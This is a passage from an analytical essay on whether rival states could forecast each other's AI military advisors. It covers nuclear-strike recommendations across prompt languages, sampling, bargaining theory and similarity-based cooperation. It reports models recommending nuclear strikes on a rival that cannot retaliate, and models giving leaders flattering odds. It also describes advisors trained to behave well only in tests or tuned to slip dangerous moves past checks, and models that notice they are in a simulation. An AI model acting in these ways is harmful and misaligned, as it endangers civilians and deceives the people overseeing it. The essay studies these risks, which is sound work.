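Even with the right model, A would have to guess what B's staff had told it. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested nine models and found that small differences in what a model is told can matter a great deal. Each model advised a fictional state, Alpha, in the last round of a contest over a resource. Alpha had nuclear weapons, and its rival had none and could not retaliate.

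In one scenario, Alpha was already winning easily and had no need to strike. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended a nuclear strike in 40 percent of runs in English, but in none in Japanese. When the two sides were evenly matched, it recommended a strike in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese.

Touchent then went back to the easy-win scenario and added a sentence telling Sonnet which language to reason in:

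| Language of the prompt | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese | 80% | 7% |

The language Sonnet reasoned in had a larger effect than the language of the prompt. The instruction to use a particular language also had an effect. When Sonnet was already reasoning in English, telling it to do so raised the strike rate from 40 to 93 percent. If B's instructions included such a sentence and A left it out, A would conclude that B's advisor probably wouldn't recommend a strike, when it almost always would.

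A can't correct for language with a simple rule. In the easy-win scenario, Gemini Pro 3.1 recommended a strike in 53 percent of runs in English, 13 percent in Japanese, and 100 percent in French and Portuguese. Five of the nine models recommended a strike in most runs in all four languages. Each rate comes from 30 runs of an artificial game whose prompts never mentioned civilians, and Touchent tested no other languages. A would have to repeat the experiment in B's language, with a scenario closer to the standoff.

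Secret information is harder to reconstruct because A may not know that it exists. Suppose A wants to know whether B will disperse more launchers if a third destroyer arrives. B's advisor recommends this 90 percent of the time if B has an agent's report that A is planning a landing, and 20 percent of the time otherwise. A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that B has such a report. The best A can do is average the two cases:

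0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

The forecast is 41 percent, but the true figure is either 90 or 20 percent, depending on what is in B's files. A can't find out which by running the model more often, because it doesn't know what those files contain.

### How often would two runs match?

Suppose A somehow exactly matches its rival's model, instructions and information. When asked how to respond to the third destroyer, the model is 60% likely to recommend dispersing more launchers, 30% likely to recommend sending the frigates closer and 10% likely to recommend firing a warning shot.

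If A runs the model once and B runs it once, independently, the chance that they get the same recommendation is:

0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46

A can do better by running the model many times and always forecasting the most common recommendation, which will be right 60 percent of the time. A hundred runs would almost certainly be enough to identify that recommendation. This method never does worse than a single run, because a single run's accuracy, the sum of the squares, is a weighted average of the three probabilities and so can't exceed the largest of them.

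More runs can't raise the accuracy above 60 percent, however, because A learns from them only how likely each recommendation is, not which one B's own run will produce. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, illustrate this with a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors at random. An opponent who knows only that each move has a one-in-three chance gains no advantage, while one who can predict the robot's draws wins every time.

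How much this matters depends partly on how B uses its advisor. If B's staff also run it a hundred times and give their leader the most common answer, both sides will almost always get "disperse more launchers," so A's forecast of the advice will almost always be right. If they run it only once, as a busy staff might, A's forecast will be right 60 percent of the time.

Alarming recommendations may be especially hard to forecast. Answers in the nuclear benchmark often changed from run to run, and Jensen and colleagues found that 78 percent of DeepSeek's nuclear recommendations came from prompts that also produced non-nuclear ones. A should therefore look at the probability of every option, not just the most common one. A 10 percent chance of a warning shot may matter more to the destroyer's captain than a 60 percent chance that some trucks will drive into the hills.

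If A intercepted one of B's briefs, it might be able to estimate how consistently B's model would make the same recommendation. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) trained forecasters to read a model's written reasoning and predict how often the model would repeat its answer. The forecasters predicted this more accurately than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did from the same text. They had to start from the weights of the model they were forecasting, which again favors a rival that has the model B uses. The experiments used two small models and questions about mathematics, logic and facts, so it isn't clear that the method would work on a crisis brief.

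### From the advice to the leader's order

A cares about what B does, and B's leader may reject the AI advisor's recommendation. Suppose A forecasts that B will disperse more launchers. If there is a 60 percent chance that B's advisor recommends this, and the leader follows the advice 70 percent of the time, whatever it says, then the chance that the advisor recommends dispersal and the leader follows is 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 percent.

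A can also be right by luck. The advisor recommends something else 40 percent of the time, and the leader rejects that advice in 30 percent of those cases. If the leader then chooses to disperse more launchers half the time, this adds 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6 percentage points, for a total of 48 percent. That may still be better than A's analysts could do without the model, but A would be wrong slightly more often than right, even with a perfect copy of B's advisor.

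Models may be poor guides to what people choose on their own. Solopova and colleagues compared models with groups of American graduate students who had the same briefings and options. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched the students 17 to 33 percent of the time. A leader who has read a model's advice should be easier to predict from it than these students were. But when B's leader disregards the advice, A's copy of the model may be little help in predicting what B does next.

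In November 2025, a wargame at George Mason University tested ChatGPT as a stand-in for the Russian government (Wolfe 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). The model played against 15 defense attachés and other military representatives from NATO countries. In the game, the crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The model's instructions listed Russian priorities, assigned weights to institutions such as the defense ministry, and included a penalty for escalation.

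The attachés found much of the model's play familiar. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. It also ordered underwater operations that Russia could deny.

But Russia specialists who reviewed the game thought the model was too rational. They expected the real Russian leadership to be more volatile, to make more symbolic threats and to take risks that reflected Vladimir Putin's personality. The model never made a direct nuclear threat. It also kept up steady pressure almost regardless of what NATO did, which is a serious fault in a forecasting tool because A needs to know how B's response would change if A sent a third destroyer or held it back.

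Wolfe suggests that the model was probably cautious because the escalation penalty rewarded caution and because general-purpose models tend toward the reasoned consensus of the texts they learn from. A different prompt might have produced a less cautious Russia, so the game doesn't show that AI models can only play cautious states. The game also doesn't show how accurate the model was, because the reviewers compared its moves with their own expectations rather than with Russia's actual behavior.

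The game also tested something slightly different from A's plan. If Russia had an AI advisor built on a similar model, that advisor might be too rational in the same way, and the simulation could forecast the advisor's advice well. The prediction of Russia's action would go wrong later, when a leader who cared about humiliation or status read the advice and did something else.

### When B knows that A is running its model

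Suppose B wants to send a supply ship to its frigates through a northern or a southern channel, and A has one destroyer free to block the ship. A's copy of B's advisor recommends the northern channel, so A sends the destroyer north.

If B suspects this, its staff can tell their advisor to assume that A is running a copy of it. The advisor now recommends the southern channel. A can give its copy the same instruction and move the destroyer south. B can expect that and go back to the northern channel. Each forecast gives B a reason to switch channels, so another layer of reasoning never settles which one B will use.

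If the two channels are equally good, the only stable outcome is for both sides to choose at random with even odds. A could then use its simulation to predict correctly that B is equally likely to use either channel, but that wouldn't help A decide where to send the destroyer.

Prediction is even harder when neither side knows exactly what the other values. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, show this with a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Each player knows how much the prizes, such as an ice cream cone or a milkshake, are worth to itself but not to the other player. A rational player randomizes only if heads and tails look exactly equally good, which almost never happens with such prizes. Each player therefore makes a definite choice, but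 if both could predict those choices, the player about to lose would switch.

Foster and Young prove that in some repeated games of this kind, perfectly rational players can't all learn to predict one another from past moves, whatever method they use. The proof doesn't rule out A's plan, because A has a copy of the model as well as the past moves. But the copy won't contain whatever B's staff wrote after thinking about A.

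B could also exploit a simulation that reveals only probabilities. In an example from the 2024 paper, Alice can lend $100,000 to a business that Bob's robot runs. She gains $20,000 if the robot cooperates and loses the $100,000 if it cheats, so she breaks even if it cooperates five times in six. If Bob knows that Alice will check the robot's probabilities, he can program it to cheat slightly less than one time in six, and she will still lend. B could similarly tune its advisor to recommend dangerous moves just rarely enough for A to tolerate.

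This contest depends on opposed interests. If A's destroyer and B's frigate were only trying to pass each other safely, B would want A to predict its course correctly and would have no reason to change course. This example doesn't show whether accurate prediction would make the wider crisis safer.

Even if B welcomed the simulation, A's copy would have to behave as it would in a real crisis. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that this may become harder as AI systems become more capable and scenarios become more complicated, because the system may be able to tell that it is in a simulation. A's copy would read intelligence reports that A had made up, and these might not look much like B's.

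### Learning tendencies instead of moves

A may have more success with general questions, such as whether B's advisor becomes more aggressive under a deadline or how much evidence it needs before it recommends dispersal. These questions require less information than predicting B's next move because A can look for patterns that hold across many possible instructions and secrets. Foster and Young note that players' average behavior can be regular even when they can't predict each other's next choice.

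The best evidence that such patterns exist comes from outside military affairs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked 16 questions about the same unknown fact. In some, they asked how likely it was, and in others they asked the model to make a decision or accept a bet that depended on it.

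Smolin and Wilder assumed that all of a model's answers to a case depended on one number, its degree of belief. They inferred that number from some answers and used it to predict the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95. The predictions remained accurate for kinds of decision and subject areas that the researchers had not used to fit their method.

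A could use the same approach to estimate how likely an attack must seem before B's model recommends dispersing the launchers. It still wouldn't know what B's advisor believed on a given day. Smolin and Wilder also found that models' beliefs changed as they reasoned, so two runs on the same evidence could end up on opposite sides of that threshold.

Some tendencies may persist from one version of a model to the next. Payne saw close parallels between the models in his nuclear crises and an older generation, which made nearly 32,000 decisions in an earlier study. In that study, Google's model exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their results. A might therefore learn something useful by consulting a version that B has already replaced.

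But a model's tendency in one kind of decision may not carry over to another. In the nuclear benchmark, Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. GPT-5.2's restraint in Payne's games largely disappeared when there was a deadline, a change its opponents failed to predict. A would therefore have to test B's model under the conditions A expected to face.

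Suppose A is thinking of ordering B's frigates to leave the shoal by Friday. It writes 50 plausible versions of B's instructions and runs each one with and without the deadline. Without the deadline, the share of runs that recommend a warning shot ranges from 2 to 30 percent, depending on the version, so A can't predict with any confidence what B will do. With the deadline, the share rises in 46 of the 50. A now has a good reason to drop the deadline, although it doesn't know which version, if any, is close to the real one.

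All 50 versions could still share a mistake. The George Mason wargame included weights for two Russian intelligence services but not for the GRU, the military intelligence service. This omission may have made the model's Russia less aggressive. If A's analysts had overlooked a hawkish faction around B's leader, writing more versions of the instructions would not have revealed it.

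## Would better prediction make the crisis safer?

If A and B learn to forecast each other fairly well, the main reason to expect fewer wars comes from bargaining theory. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that war harms both sides, so there should be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. A theory of war between rational leaders has to explain why they fail to reach it.

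### How optimism destroys a deal

Suppose the waters around the shoal are worth 100 to each side, and A and B can divide them in any proportion. A war would do 15 worth of damage to each side, and the winner would take all the waters. Each state should refuse any share worth less than 100 times its chance of winning, minus 15.

| A's estimate of its own chance | B's estimate of its own chance | A's minimum | B's minimum | Left to bargain over |
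|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 55 | 55 | Nothing (10 short) |
| 64% | 64% | 49 | 49 | 2 |
| 60% | 40% | 45 | 25 | 30 |

In the first row, the two minimums add up to 110, so no division satisfies both sides. In the last row, both accept that A has a 60 percent chance of winning, and the 30 left over is the combined cost of the war they would avoid. A deal exists as long as the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to less than 130 percent, so they don't have to agree completely.

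The first row is a case of mutual optimism, which the historian Geoffrey Blainey thought was how wars usually start. Fearon describes three ways it could arise. Leaders may believe their own rhetoric about their soldiers' courage, analysts may reach different conclusions because war is complicated, and each side may have secret information.

Related AI advisors would probably help most with the complexity, since two similar models with the same facts about ships and missiles should give similar odds. But they could make wishful thinking worse. If a model tends to give users the answers they want, one copy may give A's leader a 70 percent chance of winning while another gives B's leader the same odds. Both leaders would then be too optimistic to reach a deal, even though their advisors are identical.

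Political scientists disagree about whether mutual optimism can cause war between rational states. In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay prove that it can't if war requires both sides to prefer fighting and both know that fighting is wasteful. If state B is willing to fight, state A should take this as evidence that it has underestimated B, and B should reason the same way about A. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar reply that standard bargaining models already explain how optimism leads to war, for example when a state accepts some risk of war in return for a better deal.

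At the shoal, either side can start a war alone by opening fire. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) show that when either side can do this, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. Advisors that gave both leaders the same odds would therefore remove one possible cause of war but leave others.

### Secrets and bluffs

In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan. Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than Russia had about Japan's, and it knew how far its own army had improved. Fearon argues that Japan couldn't correct Russia's estimate, because the Russians would have dismissed a boast, and explaining the plan might have ruined it. A copy of a rival's AI advisor would also lack this kind of private information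 unless it had the rival's files.

States also have reasons to hide what they would accept. Suppose, as in one of Fearon's models, that A takes what it wants and B must accept this or fight. Both agree that A has a 60 percent chance of winning, but A doesn't know B's cost of war. If that cost is 15, B will accept being left with 25. If it is 5, B will fight rather than accept less than 35.

If A leaves B 35, there is no war and A keeps 65. If A leaves only 25, a high-cost B accepts and A keeps 75, but a low-cost B fights, and war is worth 45 to A. Leaving 25 is the better choice for A if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to be high-cost.

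Suppose A puts that chance at 80 percent. It gambles, and one crisis in five ends in war. With a perfect forecast, A would know when to leave B the larger share, which would prevent those wars. A's average result would rise from 69 to 73, but B would gain nothing, because it would still get exactly what fighting was worth to it.

If A puts the chance at 50 percent, it plays safe and leaves B 35, so there is no war to prevent. With a perfect forecast, A would only learn when it could take another 10 from B. Better prediction prevents wars when the state using it would otherwise have gambled, but it just gives a bigger share to a state that would have been cautious.

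A high-cost B therefore wants to look like a low-cost one. Fearon shows that in this kind of bargaining, A learns nothing from announcements that B can make without penalty, because B would always make whichever one led A to take less. In July 1914 the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering" from Russia. Three days later, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, partly because German leaders had predicted such warnings but wrongly expected them to be bluffs.

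To be convincing, a warning has to involve a risk or sacrifice that a bluffer wouldn't accept. Mobilizing troops can work, but it creates a real risk of war. If A could tell from its copy of B's advisor that B was serious, B might not need to mobilize. This is probably the strongest argument for better prediction, although it holds only if A trusts its copy and B hasn't designed the advisor to look tougher than B's leader.

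### Deals that neither side can trust

Even perfect knowledge doesn't help if a state would later gain by breaking the deal. Suppose A's chance of winning is 80 percent if it attacks first and 45 percent if B does, and each side counts the damage of war as equal to losing 15 percent of what is in dispute. A then needs at least 65 percent to make waiting worthwhile, and B needs at least 40 percent. Those shares add up to 105 percent, so under any deal at least one side will be tempted to attack. Fearon thinks surprise rarely gives such a large advantage. He thinks it more often narrows the range of possible deals and makes other problems harder to solve.

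The advisors could also agree on these numbers and both be wrong. Suppose A's real chances of winning are 62 percent if it attacks first and 58 percent if B does. The true minimums are 47 and 27, so a deal is available, but neither leader would trust it. Agreement between the advisors would make the mistake harder to notice. A shared error about who would win an ordinary war may do less immediate harm. If both sides accept 60–40 when the truth is 40–60, B gets a worse deal than it could have demanded, but the two can still avoid fighting.

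A reliable forecast can also be dangerous. Suppose the waters are worth 100 this year and another 100 next year, and a war now would settle both years. B has a reliable forecast that A's chance of winning a war will rise from 30 percent now to 80 percent next year. Fighting now is worth 70 + 70 − 15 = 125 to B, where 15 is B's loss from the war. If B waits, A can give it at most the whole 100 this year. Next year A can leave it with 5, because fighting would then be worth only 20 − 15 = 5 to B. Waiting is therefore worth at most 105 to B, so B attacks.

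Both would prefer a deal that gave B 100 this year and 40 next year to a war now. A would get 60 from the deal, compared with 45 from the war. But A can't commit to leaving B the 40. If B's advisor hadn't noticed that A was growing stronger, there might have been no war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to a race for superintelligence and argues that commitment problems in particular could lead to a pre-emptive war before one state wins.

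### Cooperating because the advisors are alike

Some theorists have proposed that similarity could also lead two parties to cooperate *because* they know they think alike. In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes a prisoner's dilemma that he sent by letter to 20 friends. Each had to make a single choice, without consulting the others, to cooperate with everyone else or defect against them all. In each pair, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a lone defector got $5 while the cooperator got nothing.

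Hofstadter compared the problem to arithmetic. Two children who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. If 20 people reason equally well about the same choice, they should also reach the same answer. They would then either all cooperate and earn $57 each or all defect and earn $19 each, so they should cooperate. He called this superrationality. Of the 20 friends who played, 14 defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each.

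The argument requires everyone to face the same situation and rely only on reason. They must also expect the others to do so, and expect the others to expect it. Philosophers remain divided over the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains the usual objection, which is that one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, so defecting is still better for a player whatever the other does.

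Even if one accepts Hofstadter's argument, cooperating is better only when the other player is likely enough to make the same choice. If that probability is *m*, cooperating is worth 3*m* and defecting is worth *m* + 5(1 − *m*), so *m* must be above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

Similarity can also spread fear, even when everyone prefers to cooperate. Hofstadter imagines 20 people who can each press a button for $100. If nobody presses, they all get $1,000, but if anyone presses, those who held back get nothing. Someone who feels a slight doubt may realize that the others probably feel it too. If each of the other 19 is 88 percent likely to hold back, the chance that they all do is about 9 percent, so pressing is the better choice. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt." If A's advisor became slightly more inclined to recommend a first strike, A's leader might conclude that B's similar advisor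 had changed in the same way.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) avoids the dispute about causation by letting players submit computer programs that can read each other's text. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most the payoff for mutual defection, so neither gains by switching.

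This works only if each program sees the one the other side is really using, and each side takes the action its program outputs. The programs' text must also match exactly, so even a harmless change leads to defection. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria "very brittle." They study programs that run each other instead of comparing text, and so respond the same way to any two programs that behave alike. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, also looks for a less brittle alternative. Tennenholtz's method can also sustain many outcomes, including poor ones, and the players can't tell which one to choose just by reading each other's programs.

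Rival states are unlikely to exchange code, but they might need much less than that to cooperate. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which each player submits a policy whose only input is one number, a credible measure of how different the two policies are. In the paper's example, each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 4 and the cooperator 0. Each player chooses a threshold, and their policy cooperates if the measured difference is no higher than that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1.

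If both players choose a threshold of 1, they always cooperate and each gets 3. If A lowers its threshold to 0.9 in order to defect more often, A cooperates 80 percent of the time, but B cooperates only 90 percent of the time because the policies have become less similar. A gets 3 whenever B cooperates, plus 1 whenever A defects, so its average is 3 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 2.9, slightly less than the 3 it got before.

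Two policies that always defect are also in equilibrium. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of programs against each other in a more complicated version of the game, and without special preparation the pairs generally learned to defect. When each program had first learned to cooperate with copies of itself and defect against random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs ended up partially cooperating. On average, they did slightly better than halfway between mutual defection and full cooperation.

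Language models also respond to similarity scores, though not always sensibly. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which nine models were told how similar they were to their opponent in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Six never cooperated at 0 percent and always did once the score reached a threshold between 60 and 80 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 percent of runs at a score of 80 percent, but stopped cooperating at higher scores.

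The researchers also told some models that the score came from comparing coin tosses or die rolls, which contain no information about how an opponent will behave. Gemini and Claude still cooperated when the score was high. A rival could exploit this by inventing a high score. Kundu and colleagues warn against using scores that nobody can verify.

### When leaders ignore matching advice

All these arrangements assume that the system doing the reasoning also makes the move, but an AI advisor only makes a recommendation. Suppose the standoff has Hofstadter's payoffs and both advisors recommend cooperating. A's leader knows this and thinks B's leader is 80 percent likely to follow the advice. A's expected payoff is then 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 from following the advice and 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 from defecting. B's leader can do the same calculation. The advisors' similarity makes their recommendations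 match, but it doesn't give either leader a reason to follow them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem for players who can see each other's intentions, since a player may gain by not carrying out the intention the other saw. Countries may be easier to read than individuals because they sometimes have to deliberate in public, which could help. If A's leader publicly promised to follow a jointly agreed recommendation, breaking the promise might hurt the leader politically at home. When B is certain to cooperate, A gains an extra 2 by defecting, so the promise would hold only if the political damage outweighed that gain. This seems a weak safeguard because crises move fast and much of the advice would be secret.

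In an assurance game, where each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, a leader who expects the rival to follow cooperative advice has no reason to depart from it. But Fearon doubts that two states would often go to war over such a problem, because they could solve it by talking. If he is right, similar advisors would be most reliable in crises that leaders could often resolve without them.

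### The dangers of being predictable

A state may lose out if its rival expects it to show restraint. In the bargaining example, A left B only 25 once it knew that B would accept this. In a game of Chicken, a side that always yields will always lose the shoal, and some of the models in Payne's nuclear games exploited GPT-5.2's restraint in much the same way. A state that learns this may make its advisor more aggressive, or at least harder to predict.

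A predictable attack is dangerous for a different reason, because it gives the other side a motive to strike first. In Schelling's example of surprise attack, A should attack only if it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to do so. Suppose B attacks in 10 percent of crises because of false alarms. Without a forecast, A always waits. Now suppose A gets a forecast that is equally accurate whether or not B is about to attack:

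| Accuracy of the forecast | Chance of an attack when the forecast predicts one | A's best response to that forecast | Crises that end in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 39% | Wait | 10% |
| 91% | 53% | Attack | 18.1% |
| 95% | 68% | Attack | 14.5% |
| 99% | 92% | Attack | 10.9% |
| 100% | 100% | Attack | 10% |

Real attacks are rare, so at 85 percent accuracy most predicted attacks are false alarms, and A ignores the forecast. At 91 percent, the forecast is just accurate enough to act on, and A starts wars in crises where B would have waited. The number of wars nearly doubles, and further improvements in accuracy only bring it back down to its original level.

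A still has a reason to use such a forecast. On Schelling's scale, where peace is worth 1 to each side, 95 percent accuracy raises A's average payoff slightly, from 0.85 to 0.875, while B's falls from 0.95 to about 0.84. The results would be better if A responded to the forecast by calling B over a hotline instead of attacking. Since B's attacks come from false alarms, a call might stop some of them. But A would have to reveal that it could predict the attack, and B might then attack sooner.

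Better prediction could also weaken deterrence. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* discusses a "threat that leaves something to chance," in which a state threatens to take a step that might get out of control. Suppose each side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, and the shoal is worth 100 to A and 30 to B. B won't believe that A would start such a war on purpose. But A could threaten to sail its destroyers through B's frigates at night, with a 5 percent chance of a collision that leads to nuclear war. Each side's expected loss would be 50, which is less than the shoal is worth to A but more than it is worth to B, so B should back down before A sends the destroyers.

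If B can predict that A's advisor will recommend turning away at the last minute, A's threat loses its force. B still can't predict a misheard order or a steering failure, so threats that depend on accidents would remain more credible than those that depend on doubts about what a leader will choose. Better prediction could therefore make the crisis more dangerous, because a state that found its rival could tell when it was bluffing might turn to steps that carried real danger.

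### Choosing what to reveal

States could avoid some of these dangers by making only part of their behavior predictable. In the bargaining example, both sides benefit from agreeing on the odds, but each has a reason to hide the smallest share it would accept. A could therefore explain how its advisor interprets B's moves without revealing when A would give way.

For example, A could announce a rule that its advisor treats dispersed launchers as defensive unless their crews start preparing to fire. B could then disperse its launchers to protect them, with less fear of provoking an attack. But B could also exploit the rule by dispersing the launchers openly and hiding the preparations to fire. And A could announce the rule without following it, so B may not believe the announcement. A rule about visible behavior, such as keeping A's destroyers at least 12 miles from B's frigates, would be more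 convincing because B could check every day whether A was following it.

Joint testing would show how the two systems interact, which separate tests miss. A and B could each bring an advisor to a neutral site and run the pair through invented crises where each advisor's recommendations affected what the other saw next. The host could report only a few results, such as whether small moves tended to escalate, and keep instructions and documents secret. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly imagine a mediator who gives the players their similarity score.

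The choice of test would matter a lot. Kundu and colleagues computed real similarity scores for five models and had them play one another. The models almost always defected when the scores came from a very difficult exam, on which their answers differed, but mostly cooperated when the scores came from moral dilemmas or a personality test. A and B would need to test with scenarios that resembled their actual disputes, including deadlines and false alarms.

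Either state could still bring a decoy to a joint test, train its advisor to behave well in tests, or change the advisor afterward. A good result would therefore be weak evidence that the advisors were safe. A bad result would be more useful, because both governments would learn about a problem they might want to fix. They could start by testing old versions or widely available models, which would expose fewer secrets but reveal less about the systems in use.

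Confidence-building measures are agreed steps, such as advance notice of exercises, that make military behavior easier to interpret. They don't require either side to give the other access to its advisor. Before sending the second destroyer, A could tell B when it would arrive, where it would stay and when it would leave. B's advisor could then compare the ship's movements with a stated plan instead of guessing their purpose. Such measures can also ease commitment problems. Fearon points out that a rising state may gain by limiting its new strength, because its rival is then less likely to attack before the balance of power shifts.

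A hostile state could keep these promises for a while to win trust. Suppose B thinks there is a 30 percent chance that A is planning to close the shoal, and A then honors nine notices in a row. If a hostile A would honor each notice only half the time, because the notices interfered with its plans, B's estimate should fall below 0.1 percent. If a hostile A would honor each one 90 percent of the time, the estimate should fall only to 14 percent. B should therefore give the most weight to promises that would be hard for an attacker to keep, such as leaving the area on a fixed date.

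How far B can rely on any of this depends on what would happen if B were wrong. While its launchers are in their garages and easy to destroy, a 14 percent chance of deception might be too high. If B moved them into the hills, after telling A when and why, it could accept that risk and mostly trust A's notices.
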